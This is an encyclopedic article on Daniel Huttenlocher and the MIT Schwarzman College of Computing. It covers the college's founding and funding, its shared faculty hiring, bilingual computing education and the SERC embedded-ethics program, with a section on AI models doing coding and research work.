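# Daniel Huttenlocher, the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and Computing Ethics

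## The college, its origins and its dean

Daniel Huttenlocher is an American computer scientist who has led the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing as its first dean since August 2019. The college is responsible for computing and artificial intelligence (AI) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and it works across the university's five schools: architecture and planning; engineering; humanities, arts, and social sciences; management; and science. It is named after Stephen Schwarzman, chairman and chief executive of the investment firm Blackstone, who gave the founding gift. Three ideas recur in the college's work and in Huttenlocher's public statements: that people should learn computing together with another field, that ethics should be taught within computing courses, and that universities have their own role in AI research and governance.

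### The founding and the money

MIT announced the college on October 15, 2018. In a letter to the MIT community (MIT, 2018), then-president L. Rafael Reif called it "the most profound restructuring of MIT since the early 1950s", when the university set up its schools of management and of humanities and social sciences. Much of the pressure for the change came from within MIT. About 40 percent of undergraduates were majoring in computer science, alone or jointly with another subject. Departments were creating joint majors and hiring people who knew computing, as MIT News' *FAQ on the newly established MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing* explained, and scholars even in linguistics and anthropology had begun to work with large data sets. Huttenlocher later said that computer science had 40 percent of the undergraduates and 7 percent of the faculty, as MIT Better World's *A College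 for the Computing Age* reported in 2020.

Schwarzman, who had talked with Reif about AI for several years before the gift, also had a national purpose. In the official announcement, MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future*, he said he hoped the project would be a "clarion call to our government" to invest heavily in AI. He warned that such technologies, left unchecked, "could ultimately hurt more people than they help".

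Schwarzman gave $350 million of the $1 billion that MIT committed in total. On the day of the announcement, the university had $650 million, made up of his gift and $300 million from other sources, and still had to raise more than a third of the total. MIT planned to spend the money on a new building, an endowment for 50 new professorships, and computing resources for the whole campus. It promised that the college would not reduce the resources of any other part of the university. The total has since risen to $1.1 billion, with the gift unchanged, according to the college's own history, *MIT Reshapes Itself to Shape the Future*.

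The 2018 announcement listed five promises. By early 2020 these had become three aims, which the college's *About* page still lists. The first is to support the growth of computer science and its neighboring fields, especially AI. The second is to help computing and other disciplines work together in research and teaching, "rather than place one field in service of another". The third is to change how universities study and teach the social and ethical side of computing, and to inform practice and policy in industry and government. Huttenlocher calls the second aim "bi-directional", meaning that computing changes how people think in other disciplines and those disciplines change how people do computing.

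### A college across five schools

MIT chose the word "college" to set the new unit apart from its schools. The difference is clearest in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS), the university's largest department. In 2018 MIT expected EECS to move from the School of Engineering into the college while keeping strong ties to the school. After a year of planning, it belonged to both. The department now reports to both Huttenlocher and the dean of engineering, a post that Paula Hammond has held since January 2026, according to the MIT Office of the Provost's *Leadership announcements from around the Institute* (2026).

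The planners also reorganized EECS into three overlapping units: electrical engineering, computer science, and artificial intelligence and decision-making. In the MIT Alumni Association's 2020 interview *A Conversation with the New Computing Dean*, Huttenlocher joked that alumni brought him mandates more than concerns, chiefly "Don't mess with Course 6," the number by which graduates know the department. He answered that the three units leave the department's structure basically intact and let it respond faster as the field changes.

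Other units also report to a second dean. On MIT's organization chart, the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society (IDSS), which works on statistics and the social side of technology, also reports to the dean of engineering, and the Operations Research Center also reports to the dean of the management school. The labs under Huttenlocher include the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (MIT's largest), the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, a clinic for machine learning in health, a research lab with IBM in its name, and the Quest for Intelligence, which studies intelligence in brains and machines. MIT recently renamed the Quest after the family of David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma. Siegel co-chairs the college's external advisory committee, according to MIT News' *MIT welcomes David Siegel* (2026).

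The college itself created two programs: Common Ground, for courses that several departments develop together, and Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC). In 2020 Huttenlocher was also planning a Center for Advanced Studies of Computing that would host fellows for a semester or a year. The current chart has no such center.

Students do not apply to the college itself. MIT admits undergraduates centrally, and each department or graduate program chooses its own graduate students. Professors outside computing don't have to work with the college; MIT said at the outset that taking part would be "entirely voluntary". The dean therefore has little power to compel people, and his strongest means of influence is new professorships.

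### Fifty new professors

Half of the 50 new posts were for core computing fields. The other 25 were to be shared faculty positions, held jointly by the college and a department whose main subject is not computing. MIT at first called the people in these positions "bridge" faculty and described them as the key connector between the college and the schools. Each has appointments in both the home department and either EECS or IDSS. The college runs the searches around six areas of inquiry that came from a university-wide planning process.

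MIT advertised the 50 posts as "nearly doubling" its academic capability in computing and AI, which is generous. It also said they would increase its total faculty by 5 percent, which implies about 1,000 professors. Huttenlocher put computer science at 7 percent of the faculty, which would be about 70 people. Fifty more would be an increase of about 70 percent, and half of the new professors would split their time with another department.

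The plan was to finish hiring in about five years, so by 2023 or 2024. Hiring for the shared posts was slow. MIT was already searching for the first of them in February 2020, with philosophy and brain and cognitive sciences among the partners, according to MIT Better World. By November 2022 the college had hired 25 people, only about half a dozen of them in shared positions, according to *Ushering in a new era of computing* (de Wolff, 2022). In October 2025 Huttenlocher put the shared total at 20, according to MIT SHASS's *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes 11 new faculty for 2025*. *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes seven new faculty for 2026* (Diehl, 2026) announced the latest cohort on November 10, with five of the seven in shared positions. That makes 25, so the shared half of the plan looks complete, two or three years late, provided that none of the earlier 20 has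 left. The count is slightly uncertain because Huttenlocher spoke of six new shared hires in 2025, while the announcement that quotes him names seven.

Progress on the core half is harder to establish, because the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing fills both new and existing posts each year and reports the hires together. Ten people joined 40 earlier hires in June 2024, bringing the total to 50 (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2024), but these hires did not all fill the plan's 50 new positions. Later cohorts bring the total to nearly 70. These totals are not enough to work out how many of the 25 new core posts have been filled.

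The shared hires span a wide range of fields. The 2026 group joined economics, mathematics, urban studies, and two groups in the management school. The year before, the college recruited the philosopher Brian Hedden, the historian Ben Lindquist, and Paris Smaragdis, a specialist in sound and machine learning who sits in the music section. The School of Engineering has copied the search model for a post of its own in music technology, which is modest evidence that the arrangement appeals to people other than those who devised it.

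### Huttenlocher and the dean's job

As an MIT student in the 1980s, Huttenlocher wrote a master's thesis on speech recognition at the AI Lab, then earned a doctorate in computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images. He joined the faculty of Cornell University in 1988, spent 12 years as a scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and left Xerox to co-found a financial technology company, where he was chief technology officer. He later helped create and lead Cornell's Faculty of Computing and Information Science, and from 2012 to 2019 he was the first dean of Cornell Tech, a New York City campus that combines technology with business, law, and design. These two roles are the closest to his present job because both involved building a new academic unit inside an old university.

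As of November 2026, he is still dean and is also the Panasonic Professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. He served on the board of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, from 2010 to 2022 and chaired it for the last four years. He remains a director of Amazon and of Corning, which makes glass and optical fiber.

In the 2020 alumni interview, Huttenlocher gave his clearest account of what a dean can do. He predicted that students would see new kinds of classes, majors, and minors. "But the dean doesn't plan those things," he said. "I try to build the structures that get the right people working together." MIT's formal description of the post is similar. Under the dean's leadership, the college is to "develop and sustain a shared academic structure" that connects computing to every discipline.

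Huttenlocher's description of himself as an organizer is accurate for courses, so credit or blame for a particular class or degree belongs mostly to the professors who designed it. His role is broader in other areas. He appointed key members of the leadership team, and he settles the themes of the shared searches with the provost (MIT's chief academic officer) and the five school deans. In a 2018 FAQ, MIT said it expected the first dean and the academic leadership to shape the college's focus within AI. It also left the new leadership to decide which AI work MIT should refuse on ethical grounds.

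Huttenlocher spent his first months mainly negotiating. Five working groups of faculty, students, and staff had published their reports in August 2019, the month he arrived. He and his colleagues used these reports to draft a deliberately provisional plan. They took it to the school deans, then the school councils, then the full faculty, and revised it after each round. By the college's count, the dean met with groups 73 times over that year. In January 2020, the process produced a 26-page description of the college's organization, which Huttenlocher expected to revise. He said that waiting until it was clear what to do would be the typical academic approach and a mistake.

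### Objections at the founding

By then the college's funding had caused a public dispute. In February 2019, shortly before a three-day celebration of the college's launch, a group of students, faculty, and alumni argued in *The Tech*, MIT's student newspaper, that taking Schwarzman's money was unethical. They objected to his role as an adviser to President Donald Trump, his ties to Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, and Blackstone's opposition to an affordable-housing bill in California. Inside Philanthropy's *For a University and a Top Billionaire Donor, a Huge Bet* (2018) had also noted his connection to Trump when the gift became public.

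Critics also objected to the launch program because Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, was to speak, and they called for MIT to cancel the event. A headline in *The Tech* on February 14 accused MIT of "celebrating war criminals" at an "ethical" college. MIT held the event anyway, from February 26 to 28, and protesters gathered.

Blackstone replied that advancing AI responsibly was among the most pressing challenges of the time and that "it should transcend politics". This answers the complaint about Trump better than the one about housing, which concerned the firm's own conduct. In making MIT's case for the college, Reif had called public unease about technology "a signal we must take very seriously" and proposed giving graduates the ethical and historical understanding to use technology well. That concerned what students should learn, whereas the protesters were asking whose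 money MIT should accept and whom it should honor. The college's later history of the launch names three headliners, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and mentions neither Kissinger nor the protests.

Huttenlocher had little to do with these events. MIT announced his appointment on February 21, a week after the headline and four months after the gift. He later wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with two of the speakers, Kissinger and Schmidt.

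Two further complaints were less about personalities. One student asked in *The Tech* why such a sum was not going to climate research, urban planning, economics, or political science. The shared posts have since partly addressed this complaint. Daniel Varon, who joined aeronautics and astronautics in 2025, tracks greenhouse gases by satellite, and Alexandra Cabral joined urban studies in 2026 to work on low-cost sensor networks. But departments get these posts only for work that involves computing, so the student's point about priorities stands.

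Others found the whole project "very top-down". Reif and senior colleagues had consulted faculty before the announcement, and *To build new college, MIT seeks campus and alumni input* (Dizikes, 2018) describes the series of forums that followed it. But MIT's board had endorsed the college on October 5, before the first forum on October 18, so most people on campus could influence what kind of college MIT would build but not whether to build one.

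### The Amazon board seat

Huttenlocher has been a director of Amazon since September 2016, three years before he came to MIT. According to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), he chairs the board's security committee and sits on the committee that handles leadership development and executive pay. He stood for re-election in May 2026, and Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy Filing summary* records that every company proposal passed. He has also been a director of Corning since 2015, and a ballot reproduced by Boardroom Alpha lists him for re-election there too. Wendell Weeks, Corning's longtime chief executive, also sits on both boards.

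Huttenlocher's seat on Amazon's board poses a difficulty because he also speaks on AI policy, and in 2023 co-wrote a policy brief on how the United States should govern the technology. Amazon develops AI models, rents out other companies' models, and designs the chips that run them, so rules for AI developers and public spending on computing power for researchers would both directly affect its business. As a director he owes the company loyalty, and Amazon has stock ownership guidelines for its directors, so he presumably has money at stake too. The board also takes positions on contested matters, and in 2026 it urged shareholders to reject a proposal for more reporting on how data centers affect Amazon's climate commitments. His roles as director and dean are also connected within MIT, where the MIT-Amazon Science Hub is one of the programs under the dean.

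None of this is evidence that the board seat has changed anything he has said or decided. There is also a case for the arrangement, because a dean who wants to influence industry practice learns a lot from watching a large technology company from the inside, and Amazon values his "deep insight into artificial intelligence". Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon.com Inc (AMZN) 2026 Annual Meeting* classes him as an independent director, but that means independent of Amazon's management and has no bearing on whether he is disinterested about the regulation of Amazon's industry.

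The visible safeguard is disclosure. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's official biography, *Daniel Huttenlocher*, lists both board seats, so anyone reading his views on policy can take them into account. Recusal would be a stronger safeguard, since the dean would leave certain decisions, such as those about the Science Hub, to someone else.

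## Training people in both computing and another field

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing aims to educate "computing bilinguals", which its *Common Ground for Computing Education First Year-Level Subjects* defines as students "fluent in both the language of computing and that of another discipline". The other discipline can be in science, engineering, the humanities, the arts, or social science. Huttenlocher sets a higher bar in MIT's *Thank You from Dean Daniel P. Huttenlocher*, where he describes bilinguals as "experts in computer science and machine learning" who also "deeply understand another domain". A biologist who can train a model on her own data might be fluent enough for the college's definition, but few people would call her an expert in computer science.

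### Where the word came from

When MIT announced the college in 2018, the New York Times quoted Reif as saying that it would "educate the bilinguals of the future", according to a summary by MIT News. He meant people in fields such as biology, chemistry, politics, history, and linguistics who could also apply modern computing to their work. Huttenlocher, by contrast, starts with computing experts, who then study another field.

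David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, gave a third version in a June 2019 interview with MIT News. He wanted undergraduates to master two ways of thinking, "one technical and one humanistic or social". He preferred "dual disciplinary" to "interdisciplinary", because a discipline gives students structure, conventions, and a professional identity. He thought it useful that the two would sometimes conflict. His historical work on the Apollo guidance computer had inspired much of his engineering work on precision navigation. He also warned the new college not to treat technical subjects as the core and the humanities as a "wrapper" around them.

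Mindell's version excludes many people whom the college counts as computing bilinguals. Someone trained in computer science and molecular biology, for example, meets the college's definition but not Mindell's, because both fields are technical.

All three versions ask for much more than one programming class, which can teach a student to use a tool but not to judge whether it suits the problem. It is harder to explain why a bilingual is better than a team of two specialists. *MIT senior Christine Soh integrates computer science and linguistics*, an MIT News article, presents Soh as an example of a bilingual. She worked on software that could help diagnose speech impairments in children. The work drew on linguistics to identify from a recording such things as where in the mouth a child had produced a sound and how the result differed from the usual form of the word. It drew on computing to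 look for patterns in those differences that might distinguish one underlying condition from another.

A linguist and a programmer could have divided that work between them. Huttenlocher's stated reason for training bilinguals is that "you need both sets of expertise" to solve problems at speed and at scale, but a good team has both sets. The case for training one person in both fields must rest on something more, presumably that two specialists can each fail to notice when the other has framed the problem badly. That is plausible, but on ethics Huttenlocher himself favors the team. He told de Wolff that understanding the social challenges of computing is largely a matter of bringing social scientists, humanists, and engineers together. Students could also become bilingual without a special program, as Soh did by taking two majors.

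### Common Ground courses

The college announced Common Ground, its program of joint courses, in January 2020. *Integrating computing across disciplines* (McPherson, 2021) reports that it began with three pilot courses in the next academic year. Asu Ozdaglar, the college's deputy dean of academics and head of EECS, leads the program. A committee of professors from across MIT (29 in 2021) reviews each proposal.

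Taking part in Common Ground is voluntary, as elsewhere in the college, and it awards no major, minor, or other credential, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *For Instructors*. Its main inducement is funding, typically for teaching assistants or an instructor's summer salary while a course is in development or in its first year. After that it may pay for some teaching assistants, depending on enrollment and funds, and the college encourages instructors to look for other funding, so a joint course lasts only if the departments want to keep it.

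MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *About the Common Ground* lists three usual designs for classes that combine computing with another field. Departments can share a common core and teach their own material in parallel, offer a variant of an existing class built around computational thinking in another field, or rework an existing class to use computational tools throughout.

Modeling with Machine Learning, one of the three pilots, is a 12-unit course, the usual size of a full-semester MIT class. EECS teaches every student the fundamentals of machine learning in a six-unit core. For the other six units, each student takes one module from the list below.

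| Who teaches the module | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Civil and environmental engineering | Machine learning for sustainable systems |
| Mechanical engineering | Modeling and designing physical systems |
| Materials science, chemical engineering, and biological engineering, jointly | Molecular engineering |
| Biology | Molecular and cellular biology |
| EECS | Modeling for computer science |
| Nuclear science and engineering | Nuclear applications |
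| Supply chain management | Supply chain applications |

A mechanical engineering student learns the same basic methods as a biology student, then spends the other half of the course applying them to physical systems. This saves EECS from teaching seven versions of the fundamentals and the biology department from teaching machine learning from scratch. But 12 units is one course in a degree, so it can only start someone toward Huttenlocher's standard. The course does not fit Mindell's idea, because none of the modules comes from the humanities or social sciences.

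In a 2026 talk at EmTech AI, MIT Technology Review's conference on AI, Huttenlocher said that professors taught Common Ground classes jointly with 20 departments, according to a transcript from MIT. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Common Ground Subjects* lists ten subjects with course numbers from 16 departments and three other units, which is close to his figure. Several entries date from 2023 and 2024, so the number of courses now running may differ.

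### Blended degrees

Students who want more than a course can take a blended major, which two departments run together. *Undergraduate majors count 2026-2027*, from the MIT Registrar's Office, lists four that involve computer science. The office counts each student in a joint major as half a student in each department, so its departmental figures must be doubled to get the number of students. Computation and Cognition, which EECS shares with brain and cognitive sciences, has 86 students. Computer Science, Economics, and Data Science has 79, Computer Science and Molecular Biology has 64, and Urban Science and Planning with Computer Science has 10.

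The four degrees have 239 students, including those taking one as a second major. Counting first majors only, they account for between 6 and 7 percent of the undergraduates who have chosen a major. The ordinary computer science major has 544 students and the AI major 354.

The college can't take credit for all of this. The economics degree began in 2017, before MIT had announced the college, and Computation and Cognition began in 2019, according to The Tech (2025). Computation and Cognition has also shrunk by half since the college's early years. The MIT Registrar's Office's *Undergraduate majors count 2022-2023* lists 175 students in the major, and its *Undergraduate majors count 2024-2025* lists 129.

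A general move away from computer science may explain part of the decline. The ordinary major had 823 students in 2022, according to a November 2025 article in The Tech on shrinking programming classes, so it has lost about a third since then. The AI major, which MIT introduced in 2022, may also have attracted students who would otherwise have studied computation and cognition. Demand for that major, one of the college's best examples of bilingual education, has fallen faster than demand for plain computer science.

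### Does influence run both ways?

Huttenlocher's "bi-directional" aim requires other departments to "stretch toward computing" and computing fields to "stretch toward the other disciplines", as he put it to de Wolff.

Common Ground does more for the other departments than for computing. In Modeling with Machine Learning, EECS supplies the methods and the other departments mostly supply problems to use them on. Ozdaglar similarly described the program to McPherson as a way for students to frame the problems of their disciplines computationally. Other courses on the list are better examples of exchange. EECS shares a class on data visualization and society with urban studies, and the management school and political science teach causal inference, or how to tell causes from correlations, without EECS. The only subject from a humanities department is Encoding Culture, which appears under a single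 history number from spring 2023. The shared faculty positions may do more, because they bring philosophers and historians into computing.

The worry is that computing will absorb the fields it is combined with, so that they keep their place only where they are useful to computing or computing is useful to them. Huttenlocher's own wording invites this worry, because his definition describes the other domain as one "where computing can lead to dazzling advances". The prospect of such advances is a good reason to study proteins, but it is a strange reason to study Homer's poetry.

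In an April 2026 interview published by MIT, Agustín Rayo, dean of its School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences, said the main question for universities was how to give students an education of real value in the age of AI, more than how to adapt teaching to the technology. He said students needed the skill to carry out tasks well and also "the judgment to determine which tasks are worth executing". He argued that philosophy, literature, history, and similar fields develop the parts of life that AI will not replace. Asked whether this might dilute MIT's technical strength, Rayo replied that bias, accountability, and governance were as important in AI as the technical problems, and that engineers who understood them would design better systems.

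Rayo's school shares faculty positions with the college and is designing classes with its ethics program. But he also wants to raise the standing of the humanities "for their own sake", which doesn't obviously fit the bilingual idea. His reply about better engineering does fit, but Mindell's warning about wrappers applies to it. If the humanities matter because they improve engineering, engineers will decide how much humanities teaching is enough.

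Enrollment figures give some support to the worry. The joint degree with economics has 79 students, while MIT's two majors in economics alone have 35 between them, so most students who major in economics now combine it with computer science. The joint degree with molecular biology is nearly twice the size of the biology major. But the joint degree in economics may equally be attracting people who would otherwise have studied only computing, in which case economics has gained. In brain and cognitive sciences, the department's own major grew from 35 students to 51 over the four years in which the joint degree, Computation and Cognition, halved, which is the opposite of what would happen if the joint degree were absorbing the major.

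The humanities are in a different position because they have so few majors to lose. Literature has two, both taking it as a second subject, and philosophy has one. MIT's requirement that every undergraduate take at least eight courses in the humanities, arts, and social sciences protects these fields. The requirement is much older than the college and does not depend on their usefulness to computing.

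### AI in the classroom

At EmTech AI, an audience member asked Huttenlocher how universities should change their teaching. He distinguished learning about AI from using it to learn. He said every discipline should build machine learning into its own courses, as Common Ground tries to do. On using AI to learn, he remembered professors who banned programmable calculators when he was a young student, and he thought banning AI would be the same mistake. People use AI all the time in every part of their lives, far more than engineers used slide rules.

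He did not argue for unrestricted use. AI can "wreak havoc with your ability to learn", he said, and teachers may have to ask students to pause while they work out how to guide them. The calculator analogy is weak here, because a student with a programmable calculator still had to set up the problem, while a student with a current AI model can hand over the whole assignment, including the thinking it was supposed to teach. Because people use AI everywhere, a ban will probably be hard to enforce, but teachers still have to decide which exercises students need to do unaided.

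### What happens to people who write code

In the talk, Huttenlocher also defended how MIT teaches computer science. He said students used to complain that their classes did not prepare them to be productive coders the next day. The professors agreed, and said they were teaching students to "think computationally for an entire career" in which the tools would change several times. Computational thinking, for him, means working out what a large software system is for and how best to build it. He called AI coding tools probably the biggest proof of this view in his career.

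Huttenlocher expects people who can design large systems to have better jobs than ever. He said that six good engineers with AI tools can now do in a few weeks what might have taken 50 people many months. He expects poorer prospects for the "code jockey", who is good at producing a lot of fast code, and a similar split in other occupations. He also acknowledged that some of the best software architects he knows have no college degree, and attributed their ability to experience and the right mindset.

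If good architects need experience, a company that replaces 50 engineers with six of its best will have fewer places for beginners to get it. Huttenlocher described the split when answering a question about new graduates, but he did not say how they would gain that experience.

MIT students have not followed Huttenlocher's advice very closely. All three introductory programming classes that The Tech examined have lost students since 2022–23, as he might have predicted. But Software Design, which sounds like the kind of class he recommends, fell from 140 students to 50, while Software Performance Engineering, the closest match to what he says code jockeys do, stayed at roughly 100 to 120 in most years. Degree requirements affect enrollment, so these numbers are weak evidence of what students believe about their careers.

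Evidence from AI companies strongly supports his view that writing code is becoming less valuable. According to Anthropic's prospectus for a stock market listing, its AI model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), an article on the news site Infobae, reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company doesn't say what it counts as a contribution, and volume is a poor measure of useful work. Even so, engineers there are clearly no longer paid mainly to type code.

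People trained in both computing and another field still have plenty to do. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But the AI assists scientists as they design, train, and debug new models, which suggests that people still direct the work.

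The harder question for Huttenlocher is how long people will do the directing. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's model research and development in August, up from almost nothing in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people supervising.

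Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested something close to the distinction Huttenlocher draws. They gave AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since neither the models nor the experts wrote any code, skill at writing it can't explain the result.

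The test was easier than real research in some ways, because each problem was already defined and came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, its efficiency fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The best human experts also accounted for random variation better. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while another Claude model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment. Neither the models nor the humans invented a new method in the 540 final submissions that the researchers classified.

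Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill, and models seem weaker at it. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model must pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77 percent of the time. The best model tested, Fable 5, agreed with them 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

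Huttenlocher is therefore right that coding skill was a poor basis for a career, but computational thinking may not be a safe one either. Designing experiments is a good example of computational thinking, and a machine now does it more efficiently than the experts in this test. People are still better at deciding what is worth doing and recognizing when a result is real. Both depend heavily on knowing the subject, so a bilingual's training in the other field looks more valuable than the training in computing.

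## Teaching ethics inside computing courses

Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC) is the college's attempt to get students to ask what is worth building, which is partly an ethical question. SERC works mostly by helping professors add ethical and social questions to technical assignments in their existing courses, an approach called embedded ethics. It also pays for student projects, faculty research, and public events.

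### The 2019 working group

SERC grew out of one of the five groups that planned the college. Melissa Nobles, a political scientist who was then dean of humanities, arts, and social sciences, led the group with Julie Shah, a roboticist. In February 2019 Mark Goldman, a graduate student in chemical engineering, complained in The Tech's *College of Computing working groups are missing experts on ethics* (2019) that MIT had isolated ethics in one of the five groups and left out the chaplain's office. MIT evidently fixed the omission, since the chaplain's name is on the final list of members. Goldman also asked how much of the billion dollars and how many of the 50 professorships would go to ethics. The provost replied that answers would emerge from the working groups, but Nobles and Shah's group proposed no figure for either.

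Nobles, Shah, and their colleagues finished MIT's *Working Group on Social Implications and Responsibilities of Computing Final Report* in August 2019. They judged embedded ethics "far better" for the college's purposes than one stand-alone class, required or optional. They also warned that the effort could fail if ethics became a service that another unit performs for computing, or a specialty with less prestige than the rest. Faculty and students had told them of peers and supervisors who saw ethics as "a distraction from the real work", and the group suspected that the tenure system discouraged professors from crossing disciplines.

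### Habits of mind and action

The group's guiding phrase was "habits of mind and action". SERC has since added the word "responsible" to the phrase and aims to develop these habits in people who create and deploy computing technologies, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC)* (2026).

Teaching ethics in a computing course could mean teaching any of three abilities. Suppose a programmer is building a system that decides who gets a loan. She may know enough ethical theory to explain how a utilitarian and a Kantian would judge it. She may spot a problem in her own design, such as a credit score that leaves out things that affect whether people repay. Or she may act under pressure, by telling a manager who wants to launch on Friday that the system isn't ready.

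People can have one of these abilities without the others. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study in which students in a computing ethics course worked through hypothetical dilemmas, and few used the theories they had learned. SERC's course materials mostly train people to spot problems. Acting under pressure is the hardest of the three to practice in a classroom, because students face little pressure there.

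### How the material reaches a course

Shah and David Kaiser, a physicist and historian of science who was SERC's other founding leader, described their method in MIT News' *3 Questions*. Each semester they brought together several Dean's Action Groups of eight to 12 members from across MIT. The members wrote material to fit into existing courses, from a new problem-set question to a whole final project. Instructors then adapted it to their classes.

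In one of the largest projects, a team of graduate students from computer science, philosophy, and the program in history, anthropology, and science and technology studies redesigned all 12 weekly labs in Introduction to Machine Learning, which had 600 students that semester. Students do the labs in pairs and then discuss both the ethical and technical questions with an instructor. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethical Computing and Practice* (2026) describes a class activity in another course, Software Construction, about a social media site that plans to change how it ranks posts. Students work out who would benefit, who would be harmed, and how to distribute the benefits and harms fairly.

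SERC also commissions short case studies and has published them since February 2021. According to *Fostering ethical thinking in computing* (Park, 2021), Kaiser and Shah set up an editorial board of 55 MIT faculty and senior researchers. Each case gets four to six peer reviews, half from computing and data science and half from the humanities, arts, and social sciences. Undergraduate volunteers then check whether students in different fields could follow it. The topics range from the 1988 Morris worm, an early piece of malicious software, to AI companions. The cases are free to read, and MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free course site, carries many of the assignments.

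### An assignment on labeling data

"Dataset Creation" is a homework assignment for 6.864, a course on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language). Andreas, D'Ignazio and Suresh (2026), in *6.864 Quantitative Methods for Natural Language Processing*, want students to ask who made a dataset, how they made it, and what it should not be used for. Jacob Andreas is a computer scientist and Catherine D'Ignazio works in urban studies, so the assignment is a product of the mixed teams.

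The handout, MIT's *6.864 HW2*, starts by noting that many AI systems learn from examples that people have labeled. It introduces construct validity (whether a label captures the concept it is meant to measure) and reliability (whether different people, or the same person on different days, would give the same label). It also covers the labelers' working conditions. A 2018 United Nations study found that they earned an average of $4.43 an hour, or $3.31 counting unpaid time.

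After short written reflections, students form groups and play researchers with a budget to hire labelers. They choose the categories, write instructions, and decide what to do when labelers disagree. In the last question of MIT OpenCourseWare's worksheet for this part, they say whether they have concerns about using technology for the problem at all. Each student then labels new examples using their own group's instructions, and afterward follows another group's instructions for a different task. Finally, they read and respond to an article on data.

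The comments students label are usefully ambiguous, perhaps on purpose. In one example reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare (2021), a Wikipedia user protests at being threatened and ends by calling the other person a loser. One student might label that an attack and another self-defense. If two out of three choose "attack" and the researchers use the majority label, the training data omits the disagreement and the model is trained as if the label were undisputed. Students who have just struggled with someone else's vague instructions are well placed to notice this.

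The working group found that instructors often feel, "reasonably", that ethical questions compete with their technical content. This assignment addresses that concern well, because bad labels also make a model technically worse. It is much less useful for learning to act under pressure, since a student can write that nobody should build the system and then carry on labeling.

### Scholars, grants and a prize

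Students can also apply to be SERC Scholars. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *SERC Scholars Program* offers 15 projects for 2026–27, each led by a postdoctoral researcher, on topics such as AI and the labor market. The work takes three to five hours a week and pays undergraduates $16 an hour and graduate students $25. SERC introduced seed grants for established researchers in 2024 and has funded 24 projects in two rounds. According to MIT SHASS's *The crucial human component in computing and AI*, some of the latest recipients spoke at SERC's research symposium in April 2026 on subjects including air pollution forecasts and the responsible use of computer vision.

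The Envisioning the Future of Computing Prize, an essay competition with a top award of $10,000, drew 67 entries in 2025 (The Tech, 2025). The 2026 competition asked which sector stood to gain most from AI, on balance, and what the risks were. Rachel Sava, a doctoral student in health sciences and technology, won with "Superintelligence, Superintimate", an essay on brain implants. She argued that a device that helps a paralyzed patient communicate could later let an employer monitor workers' concentration or a government police their thoughts (Diehl, 2026, *Toward a future that preserves benefits of neurotechnology for all*).

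These programs probably attract students who already care about the subject. The machine learning labs also reach other students, so they matter more for SERC's original purpose.

### The leaders and the dean

Kaiser and Shah were associate deans from September 2019 to August 2022. Caspar Hare, a philosopher who later founded the essay prize, and Georgia Perakis, of the management school, succeeded them. The current leaders are Nikos Trichakis, also of the management school, and Brian Hedden, the philosopher who came to MIT in a shared position in 2025. Hedden took up the post in January 2026, according to MIT News' *Brian Hedden named co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*.

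Huttenlocher's contribution is to sponsor the program, give it a place in the college's leadership, and defend it in public. When Hare and Perakis took over, he called bringing social and ethical questions into teaching and research "a critical component of the college mission". He promoted the case studies on similar grounds when they began. But the working group had recommended embedded ethics before he arrived, and Kaiser, Shah, their successors, and the instructors developed the material, so they are mostly responsible for the quality of the labs.

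### Numbers and effects

More than 2,100 students took courses with new SERC content in 2021, about 500 of them in the schools of humanities, management, and architecture. Over their three years, Kaiser and Shah worked with about 80 faculty members, according to MIT News' *Caspar Hare, Georgia Perakis named associate deans of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*. De Wolff presented the enrollment figure as proof of "demand and impact". It doesn't prove demand for the ethics content, because students take courses like Introduction to Machine Learning for the technical material. Nor does it prove impact, since it doesn't distinguish students who met one ethical question from those who met a dozen.

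The college does not appear to have published a newer enrollment total or an evaluation of what students learned. It currently lists 16 subjects that have worked with SERC, half of them in EECS. In *A responsible path to computing advances* (Zimmerman, 2020), Kaiser said he wanted "substantial, unavoidable moments" of this kind throughout undergraduate training. Sixteen subjects, some of them electives, probably fall short of that goal.

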